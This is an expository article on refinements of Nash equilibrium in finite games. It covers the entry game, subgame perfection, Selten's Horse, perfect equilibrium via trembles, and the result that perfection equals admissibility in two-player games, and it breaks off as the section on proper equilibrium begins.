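# Perfect and Proper Equilibrium in Finite Games and Their Characterisation by Lexicographic Beliefs

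## Why is Nash equilibrium not enough?

Perfect equilibrium and proper equilibrium are solution concepts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Reinhard Selten defined perfect equilibrium in 1975, and Roger Myerson defined proper equilibrium in 1978. Both refine the older concept of Nash equilibrium by keeping only the equilibria that would survive if players occasionally made small mistakes. In 1991 Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel described these surviving equilibria without assuming any mistakes. They used ranked beliefs, in which a player's second-ranked guess matters only when the first leaves a tie.

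A defect in Nash equilibrium motivates all of this work, and it can appear even in a game with two players and two choices each.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A finite game in normal form consists of a finite set of players and, for each player $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of pure strategies and a payoff function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. The players choose independently. As Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) point out in *A Course in Game Theory*, they need not choose at the same moment, so long as nobody learns another player's choice before making their own. A two-player game can be written as a table in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

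A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. One can think of it as deliberate randomising, or as the other players' uncertainty about what this player will do. A pure strategy counts as a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single choice. A profile $s$ is a list of strategies, one per player, and player $i$'s expected payoff from it is the average of the payoffs, weighted by how likely each combination $a$ of pure strategies is:

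$$u_i(s)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j}s_j(a_j)\Big)\,u_i(a).$$

A strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies if no other strategy gives the player a higher expected payoff against them. A mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy it plays with positive probability is a best reply. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by deviating alone. The idea goes back to *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). There, one profile "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best reply to the other profile, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

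Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In Matching Pennies, two people each show a coin; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. But if each shows heads with probability one half, neither can do better by changing strategy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. His proof adjusts each player's strategy by shifting probability towards any pure strategy that would give a higher payoff than the player's current expected payoff. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some strategy profile unchanged. At that profile, no player can gain by switching to a pure strategy, because at least one strategy the player uses gives no more than the player's expected payoff,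 and its probability would fall if any other strategy offered a gain.

The usual argument for Nash equilibrium starts with a theory that recommends a strategy to each player and is known to all of them. If the recommendations did not form a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring them, and the theory would defeat itself. Van Damme (2002) sets out this argument in *Strategic Equilibrium*, then asks the question that motivates the rest of the subject, which is whether a sound theory could recommend every Nash equilibrium or only some of them.

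### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to go into a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it earns 1 elsewhere and the incumbent earns 3. If it enters, the incumbent can yield and share the market, which gives each firm 2, or fight a price war, which leaves both with 0. As a tree, with the entrant's payoff first:

```
Entrant
├── Out ──────────────────── (1, 3)
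└── Enter ─── Incumbent
              ├── Yield ──── (2, 2)
              └── Fight ──── (0, 0)
```

We can turn the tree into a table by having each firm choose its plan in advance. The incumbent's strategy "Fight" then means "fight if the entrant comes in", so the incumbent can choose it even if the entrant stays out.

| | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

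The entrant enters with probability $p$, and the incumbent plans to fight with probability $q$. The entrant expects $2(1-q)$ from entering and 1 from staying out, so it prefers to enter when $q < 1/2$ and to stay out when $q > 1/2$. The incumbent expects $2p+3(1-p)$ from Yield and $3(1-p)$ from Fight, so Yield gives it $2p$ more.

If there is any chance of entry, Yield is the incumbent's only best reply, and against Yield the entrant does best to enter for certain. This gives the equilibrium (Enter, Yield). If there is no chance of entry, Yield's lead of $2p$ over Fight is zero, so any plan is a best reply for the incumbent. If it plans to fight, the entrant does best to stay out, which gives the equilibrium (Out, Fight). There are also equilibria in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight with probability between one half and 1. They work the same way as (Out, Fight)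 and have the same fault.

The equilibrium (Out, Fight) is flawed because the entrant stays out for fear of a price war that would not happen. If it entered, the incumbent would get 2 from yielding and 0 from fighting, so it would yield. The entrant can work this out beforehand, so the threat of a price war should not deter it. Osborne and Rubinstein call such a threat not credible. Agreeing on (Out, Fight) in advance would not help, because nothing in the game binds the incumbent to fight. If the incumbent could bind itself, say by signing a contract that made yielding ruinous, the firms would be playing a different game with an extra move at the start.

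### Why the definition lets it through

Expected payoff gives no weight to events with probability zero. When the entrant is certain to stay out, the incumbent's plan for responding to entry has no effect on its expected payoff, so a foolish plan yields the same expected payoff as a sensible one. Nash equilibrium only requires a strategy to be optimal when evaluated at the start of the game. This implies that the strategy is also optimal at every point that play reaches with positive probability, but not that it is optimal at points that play never reaches.

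This matters because the entrant's decision depends on what would happen at a point that is never reached. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit Selten with seeing that two unreasonable expectations can support each other. The entrant stays out because it expects a fight. The incumbent can plan to fight without lowering its payoff because it expects the entrant to stay out. Each firm maximises its payoff given what it expects, so their plans satisfy Nash's definition, which checks each firm separately.

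### Dominance and admissibility

The table shows the weakness of Fight even if we ignore threats and who moves first. If the entrant chooses Out, the incumbent gets 3 from either Yield or Fight. If the entrant chooses Enter, the incumbent gets 2 from Yield and 0 from Fight. So Yield is never worse for the incumbent than Fight, and is sometimes better.

One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff against every combination of the opponents' pure strategies. It *weakly dominates* the other if its payoff is at least as high against every combination and higher against at least one. The dominating strategy may be mixed in both cases. For example, a player might have three strategies against an opponent with two. The first gives 3 against one of the opponent's strategies and 0 against the other, the second does the reverse, and the third always gives 1. Neither of the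 first two strictly dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.5 whatever the opponent does, so this mixture strictly dominates the third.

Nash noted in 1951 that a strictly dominated strategy can never appear in an equilibrium, since it is never a best reply. Weakly dominated strategies can appear, and Nash's paper gives an example. Two players have two strategies each, and both get 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second strategy is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone, even though the first strategy weakly dominates the second for each player. Nash listed this equilibrium as "an example of instability".

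A strategy is called *admissible* if no other strategy weakly dominates it. A belief is a probability distribution over what the opponents will do. If a belief gives positive probability to every combination of the opponents' strategies, a weakly dominated strategy cannot be a best reply to it, because the dominating strategy does at least as well against every combination and better against at least one. Conversely, in finite games every admissible strategy is a best reply to some belief that gives every combination positive probability. Osborne and Rubinstein set this result as an exercise and trace it to Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell in 1953. So a player can justify an admissible strategy without ruling out anything the opponents might do, whereas the incumbent can justify Fight only if it is certain that the entrant will stay out.

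An obvious repair is to ban weakly dominated strategies, and in the entry game that is enough, since (Enter, Yield) is all that remains. It is tempting to go further and repeat the operation, deleting weakly dominated strategies, then those that have become weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on. With weak dominance, however, the result can depend on the order of deletion. Osborne and Rubinstein give this game:

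| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete T first, R weakly dominates L, so player 2 chooses R and the payoffs are (2, 1). If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R, so player 2 chooses L and the payoffs are (1, 1). Hillas and Kohlberg attribute this dependence on order to a conflict between admissibility and iterated deletion. Admissibility is justified by the idea that strategies nobody expects to see still matter for breaking ties, but iterated deletion treats some of those strategies as if they did not matter at all.

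Admissibility can also do too little. In another of Hillas and Kohlberg's examples, player 1 can stay out, which gives payoffs of (5, 4), or enter and then play a simultaneous game in which player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L, C or R:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **Enter, then U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **Enter, then D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

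In this game, no strategy weakly dominates another. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to toss a coin between L and C, so entering would give player 1 at most 4. But the game that follows entry has several Nash equilibria, which give player 1 a payoff of 8, 7 or 6. If the players would play any of these after entry, player 1 should enter. The coin toss is not part of any equilibrium of the game after entry, and it can be part of an equilibrium of the whole game only because player 2 never has to carry it out.

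### Selten's remedy of 1965

Selten's answer uses the game tree. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that forms a game in its own right. It starts at a single point where the player about to move knows exactly where play has got to, and it includes everything that can follow. Anyone moving inside the subgame must also know that they are inside it. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game whose strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach.

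We can find the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite tree by backward induction. We take a subgame that contains no smaller one, replace it with the payoffs from one of its Nash equilibria, and repeat until we reach the start of the tree. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so each step has a solution and every finite tree has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. In the entry game, the only proper subgame (one smaller than the whole game) is the incumbent's decision after entry. Its equilibrium is Yield, with payoffs (2, 2). The entrant gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters. (Enter, Yield) is therefore subgame perfect, and (Out, Fight) is not. In Hillas and Kohlberg's larger game, the same procedure eliminates staying out, which admissibility could not do.

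Selten introduced subgame perfection in a German paper because he needed it to solve his model of competition among a few firms. Econlib's biography quotes him as saying he did not suspect that people would later cite the paper "almost exclusively for the definition of subgame perfectness".

Real incumbents do sometimes fight, often to deter the next entrant. This is no objection to the analysis of the single entry game, whose payoffs are supposed to include everything the incumbent cares about. In 1978 Selten studied a longer version, which he called the chain store paradox. An incumbent has shops in a finite number of towns and faces a new potential entrant in each, one after another. In the last town there is no later entrant to deter, so the incumbent yields. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore cannot deter the last entrant, so the incumbent yields there too, and the same reasoning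 applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the logic but doubted that anyone would act on it, and he concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may be a poor guide to what people do. Others have blamed the model, and van Damme describes later versions in which a tiny chance that the incumbent prefers fighting makes early price wars worthwhile.

Selten had meanwhile found a different problem with his definition. It rules out no Nash equilibria when the game tree has no proper subgames. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) shows this with an example in which the entrant has two ways of entering that lead to the same payoffs and that the incumbent cannot tell apart. The incumbent's decision then no longer starts a subgame, so (Out, Fight) satisfies the definition again. In 1965 Selten had called the equilibria that satisfy his definition "perfect", but in his *Reexamination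 of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he judged that name premature, renamed them "subgame perfect", and kept "perfect" for a stronger concept.

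## What is a perfect equilibrium?

Selten arrived at the stronger concept through a three-player example now called Selten's Horse. The game has two families of equilibria. All of them are subgame perfect, but one family relies on a choice that no sensible player would make.

### Selten's Horse

Player 1 moves first and chooses L or R. L passes the move to player 3, and R passes it to player 2. Player 2 can end the game with R or pass the move to player 3 with L. Player 3 then chooses L or R without knowing which of the other two passed the move. The payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 appear in that order:

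```
Player 1
├── L ─── Player 3
│         ├── L ──────────── (0, 0, 0)
│         └── R ──────────── (3, 2, 2)
└── R ─── Player 2
          ├── L ─── Player 3
          │         ├── L ── (0, 0, 1)
          │         └── R ── (4, 4, 0)
          └── R ──────────── (1, 1, 1)
```

Player 3's two decision points form an *information set*, a group of points that the player moving there cannot tell apart. A *behaviour strategy* gives a probability to each choice at each of a player's information sets. In the Horse every player has one information set and two choices, so a single number describes each player's strategy. Selten used $p_i$ for the probability that player $i$ chooses R.

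Player 1 expects $3p_3$ from L and $p_2+4(1-p_2)p_3$ from R. If player 2 gets to move, player 2 receives 1 from R and expects $4p_3$ from L. Player 3's choice matters only if player 3 gets to move. Choosing R contributes $2(1-p_1)$ to player 3's expected payoff, and choosing L contributes $p_1(1-p_2)$.

Suppose player 1 always chooses L, so $p_1=0$. Player 3 gets 2 from R and 0 from L, so $p_3=1$. Player 1 then earns 3, and switching to R would earn $4-3p_2$, which is no better when $p_2\ge 1/3$. Player 2 never moves, so every value of $p_2$ is a best reply. The profiles with $p_1=0$, $p_3=1$ and $1/3\le p_2\le 1$ therefore form one family of equilibria.

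Now suppose $p_1>0$, so that player 2 sometimes has to move. If $p_3$ were above 1/4, player 2 would choose L. Player 1 would then get $4p_3$ from R and only $3p_3$ from L, and would always choose R. Player 3 would therefore move only after player 2 had chosen L, would get 1 from L and 0 from R, and would never choose R, which contradicts $p_3>1/4$. So $p_3$ is at most 1/4, and player 1 expects at most 3/4 from L. Player 1 expects exactly 1 from R, because player 2 chooses R if $p_3<1/4$, and both of player 2's choices give player 1 an expected payoff of 1 if $p_3=1/4$. So $p_1=1$. If $p_3<1/4$, player 2 strictly prefers R, so $p_2=1$. If $p_3=1/4$, player 3 sometimes chooses R, which is a best reply only if player 2 never chooses L, so again $p_2=1$. The other family is therefore $p_1=p_2=1$ with $p_3$ anywhere from 0 to 1/4.

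The equilibria with $p_1=0$ are the unreasonable ones, because of player 2's strategy. Suppose player 1 chooses L and the other two choose R. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, ask what happens if all three players regard this as the rational way to play but player 2 is called on to move. Player 1 must have chosen R, so the shared belief was wrong about player 1. If player 2 still expects player 3 to choose R, player 2 should choose L, which gives a payoff of 4 instead of 1. Player 1 can foresee this and will choose R to get 4 instead of 3. As in the entry game, the original strategies form a Nash equilibrium only because player 2 never has to move.

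Subgame perfection does not rule out the bad family. A subgame cannot start at player 2's decision point, because player 3 may move later without knowing whether play passed through that point. The Horse has no proper subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Admissibility does not rule it out either, since no strategy in the Horse weakly dominates another. The bad family gives all three players higher payoffs than the good one, (3, 2, 2) against (1, 1, 1), and it was the more common of the two outcomes when Neugebauer and colleagues had people play the game.

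### Games with small mistakes

Selten's solution was to ensure that play can reach every information set. In a *perturbed game*, every choice $c$ at every information set has a minimum probability $\eta(c)>0$, and the minimums at any one information set sum to less than 1. The tree and the payoffs stay the same, but players may use only strategies that give each choice at least its minimum probability.

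The minimums stand for mistakes, or *trembles*. In van Damme's account of the model, a player at information set $h$ suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability $\varepsilon_h$. Some unspecified psychological mechanism then takes over and picks each choice $c$ with a positive probability $\sigma_h(c)$. If the player intended to choose $c$ with probability $s_h(c)$, the actual probability is

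$$(1-\varepsilon_h)\,s_h(c)+\varepsilon_h\,\sigma_h(c).$$

The second term is the minimum probability $\eta(c)$. Mistakes at different information sets are independent, even when the sets belong to the same player, and the chance of a mistake does not depend on what the player meant to do.

In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, every player does as well as the minimum probabilities allow, given the other players' strategies. Play reaches every information set with positive probability, so a choice that does worse than another at the same information set gets exactly its minimum probability. A *test sequence* is a sequence of perturbed games in which all the minimums go to zero. Selten called a strategy profile a perfect equilibrium if, for at least one test sequence, it is the limit of equilibria of the perturbed games.

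The Horse shows how this works. Let every choice have the same minimum probability $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small. If player 3 chose R with probability above 1/4, player 2 would choose L as often as possible and player 1 would choose R as often as possible. Player 3 would then almost always be moving after player 2, and would prefer L. If player 3 chose R with probability below 1/4, players 1 and 2 would both choose R except for their mistakes. Player 3 would then get $2\varepsilon$ from R, thanks to player 1's mistakes, and $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$ from L, thanks to player 2's, and would prefer R. So the perturbed game can be in equilibrium only at $p_3=1/4$. Player 1 still prefers R, while player 2 is indifferent and must choose L just often enough to keep player 3 indifferent too:

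$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-p_2)=2\varepsilon.$$

| Minimum probability | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.778 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

The limit is $(1,1,1/4)$, a member of the reasonable family. Other trembles lead to other members. If player 2's minimum probability for L is $3\varepsilon$ and all other minimums are $\varepsilon$, player 3 gets more from L than from R, and the limit is $(1,1,0)$. If player 2's minimum for L is exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, player 3 is indifferent when player 2 plays L with only that probability, and the limit of $p_3$ can be any value up to 1/4. So every equilibrium in the family with $p_1=p_2=1$ is perfect.

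No test sequence leads to the other family. Near any member of that family, $p_3$ is close to 1, and player 2's turn is reached with positive probability because player 1 sometimes chooses R by mistake. Player 2 gets almost 4 from L and 1 from R, so player 2 chooses R only with the minimum probability allowed. That minimum goes to zero along the test sequence, but $p_2\ge 1/3$ for every member of the family.

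Weibull (2013), in *Finite games in normal form, part II*, summarises Selten's position as the view that full rationality is the limit of bounded rationality as the bounds vanish. Van Damme gives a philosophical reason for defining rational play through irrational play. To see that a choice is optimal, a player has to ask what would have happened after a different choice, but if everyone is rational, the different choice never occurs. The question is therefore counterfactual, like asking what would happen if a careful driver ran a red light. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had proposed evaluating counterfactuals in the possible world most similar to ours in which the "if" part is true. A perturbed game is such a world, since it differs very little from the original game and every move in it is sometimes played.

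Letting players slip is only one way to perturb a game. One could instead suppose that players never slip but that their payoffs differ slightly from those in the model. Van Damme notes that different perturbations can yield different answers. Selten's approach also requires a player who sees an unexpected move to treat it as a slip and to go on expecting sensible play from everyone, including the player who slipped.

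### One agent for every information set

Selten's definition applies to game trees, and he thought that it had to. His argument in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* is that the normal form does not contain enough information to reveal even subgame perfection, so it is an inadequate basis for studying anything stronger. An example of van Damme's shows what goes missing. Consider this table:

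| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter, then T** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Enter, then B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game could come from a tree in which player 1 first decides whether to enter, and player 2 sees that decision. If player 1 enters, a subgame begins in which player 1 chooses between T and B while player 2 simultaneously chooses between L and R. In this subgame, T strictly dominates B, and player 2's best reply to T is L, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. So in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 enters and chooses T.

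The same table could come from a tree in which player 1 picks one of the three rows in a single move and player 2 picks a column without learning anything. This tree has no proper subgame. Staying out and R form a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gets 2 and would get at most 1 from entering, and the equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect. A rule that looks only at the table has to give the same verdict on both trees, whereas subgame perfection gives different ones. (The first tree really has two strategies that involve staying out, one with a plan to choose T after entry and one with a plan to choose B. The table merges them because they always lead to the same payoffs.)

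Selten replaced the normal form with the *agent normal form*, which splits each player into agents, one for every information set, and treats each agent as a separate player with the original player's payoffs. In the first tree, player 1 becomes two agents, one who decides whether to enter and one who chooses between T and B. A perfect equilibrium of a game tree is a perfect equilibrium of its agent normal form. Each agent trembles separately, whereas a player in the ordinary normal form trembles over a whole plan at once, and this difference can change which equilibria are perfect. In the Horse every player has only one agent, so the two forms coincide.

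John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a field in 1944, however, held that reducing a game tree to its normal form loses nothing essential, as Huttegger recalls. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens defended a similar view in 1986. They argued, as van Damme reports, that a game is a collection of individual decision problems that the players solve at the same time. A player who means to deviate at a later information set can plan the deviation before the game starts, so the normal form already contains everything relevant to the decision. They concluded that a solution should depend only on the normal form, and that it should not change when a pure strategy that duplicates a mixture of existing ones is added.

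### Why perfect equilibria exist

Selten proved that every finite game tree with *perfect recall* has at least one perfect equilibrium. Perfect recall means that players never forget what they once knew or did. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to show that each perturbed game has an equilibrium. Van Damme uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, but Nash's existence result is enough. Each choice of an agent has a corresponding extreme strategy, which gives every other choice its minimum probability and this choice all the remaining probability. Every strategy that respects the minimums is a mixture of the agent's extreme strategies, and its expected payoffs are the corresponding weighted averages of theirs. The perturbed game is therefore equivalent to an ordinary finite game whose pure strategies are these extreme strategies, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

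The second step is to take a test sequence and pick one equilibrium from each of its perturbed games. These equilibria lie in the set of strategy profiles, which is closed and bounded, so some subsequence converges. The corresponding perturbed games also form a test sequence, so the limit is a perfect equilibrium.

The limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the unperturbed game. Payoffs change continuously with the strategies, so if a player could gain by deviating from the limit, a nearly identical deviation would also bring a gain in perturbed games far enough along the sequence. No such deviation exists, because the profiles in those games are equilibria. Play in a perturbed game reaches every subgame with positive probability, so the equilibrium strategies are also optimal within each subgame, subject to the minimum probabilities. By continuity, the limit strategies are optimal in each unperturbed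 subgame. A perfect equilibrium of a game tree is therefore always subgame perfect.

Perfect recall matters because the agents optimise one at a time, while a real player could change plans at several information sets at once. When players remember their own past and every information set is reached with positive probability, a player cannot improve by changing several plans if no single agent can improve alone. The proof starts at the player's last information sets and works backwards.

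The theorem also depends on the game being finite. Van Damme gives an example in which two players each name a number between 0 and 1/2. The payoffs are continuous, and the best reply to any positive number is half of it. The only equilibrium is for both players to name 0. But naming 0 always earns nothing, while naming any positive number earns a positive payoff unless the opponent names 0, so both equilibrium strategies are weakly dominated. Theorists still disagree about how to extend the concept to infinite games like this one, and *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) reviews several proposals.

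### Perfection in the normal form

The definition also applies to any payoff table if we treat it as a game in which each player moves once. In a perturbed game, each player $i$ must play every pure strategy $a$ with at least a minimum probability $\eta_i(a)>0$. A profile $s$ is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria $s^k$ of perturbed games whose minimums go to zero. From here on, "perfect equilibrium" has this meaning unless a game tree is specified.

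There are two other ways to state the condition, both easier to use. Weibull's version drops the minimums. A fully mixed profile, which gives every pure strategy positive probability, is *ε-perfect* if each pure strategy that is not a best reply to the profile has probability at most $\varepsilon$. A perfect equilibrium is then a limit of ε-perfect profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In van Damme's other version, $s$ is perfect if some sequence of fully mixed profiles $s^k$ converges to $s$ and, for every player $i$ and every $k$, the strategy $s_i$ is a best reply to $s^k$. In symbols, for every mixed strategy $x_i$ of player $i$,

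$$u_i(s_i,\,s^k_{-i})\;\ge\;u_i(x_i,\,s^k_{-i}),$$

where $s^k_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of the other players in $s^k$.

All three versions give the same profiles. The first step in showing this is that equilibria of the perturbed games are ε-perfect. In such an equilibrium, a pure strategy that is not a best reply has exactly its minimum probability, so we can take $\varepsilon$ to be the largest minimum in that game. This $\varepsilon$ goes to zero along the sequence of games.

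Let $s^k$ be a sequence of $\varepsilon_k$-perfect profiles that converges to $s$, with $\varepsilon_k \to 0$. If $s$ gives a pure strategy positive probability, then for all large enough $k$, $s^k$ gives it more than $\varepsilon_k$, so it must be a best reply to $s^k$. Since there are finitely many pure strategies, for all large enough $k$ every pure strategy that player $i$ uses in $s$ is a best reply to $s^k$, and so is $s_i$ itself.

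Finally, suppose that each $s_i$ is a best reply to every profile in a fully mixed sequence $s^k$ converging to $s$. We need perturbed games that have these profiles as equilibria. For each pure strategy that $s_i$ does not use, we set the minimum to its probability in $s^k_i$, which goes to zero because $s^k$ converges to $s$. For each pure strategy that $s_i$ uses, we choose a minimum below its probability in $s^k_i$, and let these minimums go to zero as well. Then only strategies that $s_i$ uses have more than their minimum probability, and these are best replies to $s^k$, so $s^k$ is an equilibrium of the perturbed game. Hence $s$ is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games, which completes the proof of equivalence.

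The version with best replies makes it easy to see that many equilibria are perfect. If an equilibrium is fully mixed, the sequence can repeat it. An equilibrium is *strict* if every player's strategy is the only best reply to the others'. Each strategy then remains the only best reply when the others' strategies change by a small enough amount, so any fully mixed sequence close enough to the equilibrium works. Perfection can therefore exclude an equilibrium only if some player is indifferent between a strategy they use and another one, and the other players leave some strategy unused.

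### One sequence of trembles is enough

Every version of the definition requires a perfect equilibrium to be robust against *some* sequence of trembles, not against every kind of mistake. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* points out that an equilibrium which is not perfect cannot be a good prediction under any theory in which mistakes are possible but improbable. Perfection only guarantees that an equilibrium is a good prediction under at least one such theory, which might be a strange one.

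A stricter definition would require an equilibrium to survive all trembles, but then some games, including the Horse, would have no solution. When all minimums in the Horse are equal, every sequence of equilibria of the perturbed games converges to $(1,1,1/4)$. When player 2's minimum for L is three times the others, every such sequence converges to $(1,1,0)$, so no single profile survives both kinds of tremble. In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Selten assumed that all mistakes are equally likely, which leaves only $(1,1,1/4)$ in the Horse. Other theorists kept the robustness requirement but allowed a solution to be a set of equilibria, which can be robust even when none of its members is.

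### With two players, perfection means admissibility

A Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game is perfect exactly when both strategies are admissible, so we can recognise perfect equilibria in these games without constructing any trembles. Van Damme published this result in 1983.

In a normal-form game with any number of players, a perfect equilibrium contains no weakly dominated strategies, because each strategy in it is a best reply to fully mixed strategies of the others, and a weakly dominated strategy never is. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that an equilibrium that is perfect in a game tree can contain weakly dominated strategies.

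For the other direction, let $(s_1,s_2)$ be a Nash equilibrium in which both strategies are admissible. An admissible strategy is a best reply to some fully mixed strategy of the opponent, so there is a fully mixed $t_2$ to which $s_1$ is a best reply and a fully mixed $t_1$ to which $s_2$ is a best reply. Now let each player use the equilibrium strategy most of the time and the fully mixed one with probability $1/k$:

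$$s_1^k=\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)s_1+\frac1k\,t_1,\qquad s_2^k=\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)s_2+\frac1k\,t_2 .$$

These strategies are fully mixed and converge to $s_1$ and $s_2$ as $k$ grows. Any strategy $x$ of player 1 has the expected payoff

$$u_1(x,s_2^k)=\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)u_1(x,s_2)+\frac1k\,u_1(x,t_2).$$

The choice $x=s_1$ maximises the first term because $(s_1,s_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium, and it maximises the second because $s_1$ is a best reply to $t_2$. So $s_1$ is a best reply to $s_2^k$ for every $k$, and by the same calculation $s_2$ is a best reply to $s_1^k$. The equilibrium is therefore perfect.

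The proof relies on $t_1$ and $t_2$, which exist by a separating hyperplane theorem. If player 2 has $n$ pure strategies, each mixed strategy $x$ of player 1 gives a vector of $n$ entries, which are the payoff of $x$ minus that of $s_1$ against each of those pure strategies. These vectors and their positive multiples form a closed convex cone $K$. If $s_1$ is admissible, the only vector in $K$ without negative entries is zero, because any other would come from a strategy that weakly dominates $s_1$. So $K$ does not meet the set of probability distributions over player 2's pure strategies. That set is convex, closed and bounded, so a hyperplane strictly separates it from $K$. This means there are a vector $q$ and a number $c$ such that $q\cdot d\le c$ for every $d$ in $K$ and $q\cdot e>c$ for every distribution $e$.

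Since $K$ contains zero, $c$ is at least 0. Since $K$ also contains all positive multiples of its members, $q\cdot d\le 0$ for every $d$ in $K$; otherwise $q\cdot(md)$ would exceed $c$ for a large enough $m$. Taking $e$ to be each pure strategy in turn shows that every entry of $q$ is positive. Dividing $q$ by the sum of its entries therefore gives a fully mixed strategy $t_2$, and $q\cdot d\le 0$ means that no strategy does better than $s_1$ against $t_2$.

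The theorem holds only for two-player games. Van Damme notes that with three or more players, an equilibrium in admissible strategies need not be perfect. The Horse is an example, since its unreasonable equilibria use only admissible strategies.

In the entry game, Yield weakly dominates Fight and every mixture that includes Fight, so by the theorem (Enter, Yield) is the only perfect equilibrium. If the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, Yield gives the incumbent $2\varepsilon$ more than Fight. The threat to fight depended on the two actions giving the incumbent the same payoff when the entrant was certain to stay out, and any positive $\varepsilon$ breaks that tie.

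Weibull applies perfection to a wage offer. A firm offers a job candidate a whole-number wage between 0 and 100, and earns 100 minus the wage if the candidate accepts and nothing otherwise. The candidate could earn 30 elsewhere. A plan for the candidate specifies a response to every offer, and a plan such as "reject anything below 80" can support a Nash equilibrium with a wage of 80. Every wage from 30 to 100 occurs in some Nash equilibrium. But a plan that rejects an offer above 30 is weakly dominated by the same plan with that one response changed, and so is a plan that accepts less than 30. The admissible plans differ only in how they respond to an offer of exactly 30, which leaves the candidate indifferent. The two perfect equilibrium wages are therefore 30, which the firm offers if the candidate would accept it, and 31, which the firm offers if the candidate would reject 30.

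With mixed strategies some care is necessary, because a mixture of admissible pure strategies can be inadmissible. Consider this game:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Player 2 always does best with X, and player 1 then gets 1 from every row, so any strategy of player 1 forms a Nash equilibrium with X. A and B are both admissible, since A is the best row against Y and B is the best row against Z. An even mixture of A and B is not admissible, because it gives 1.5 against Y and Z, where C gives 2, and it ties with C against X. So (A, X) and (B, X) are perfect, but the even mixture is not part of any perfect equilibrium.

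Perfection can also discard the equilibrium that both players like best. Dán (2025), in *Lecture 04*, asks students to find the equilibria of the following game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The pure equilibria are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R), with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 to each player. M weakly dominates both T and B, and C weakly dominates both L and R, so only (M, C) is perfect. The case against (T, L) is obvious, because neither player can lose anything by moving away from it. The case against (B, R) is weaker. If player 2 chooses R, player 1 gets 2 from either M or B, and M is better only because player 2 might choose C by mistake. When the chance of that mistake is one in a million, switching from B to M raises player 1's expected payoff by one millionth but reduces player 2's from 2 to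 almost nothing. Player 2 has the same incentive to switch from R to C, and if both switch, each gets 1. Two players who trusted each other would have good reason to ignore so small a gain, but Selten's definition, like Nash's, assumes that players take any gain in their own expected payoff, however small.

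## What does proper equilibrium add?

A perfect equilibrium needs only one sequence of trembles to support it, and Selten's definition allows a ruinous mistake to be more likely than a mild one in that sequence. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, defined proper equilibrium to exclude such sequences. As Weibull presents it, Myerson objected that an equilibrium that is not perfect can become perfect when a player gains an extra option that they would never use.

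### A third strategy for the entrant

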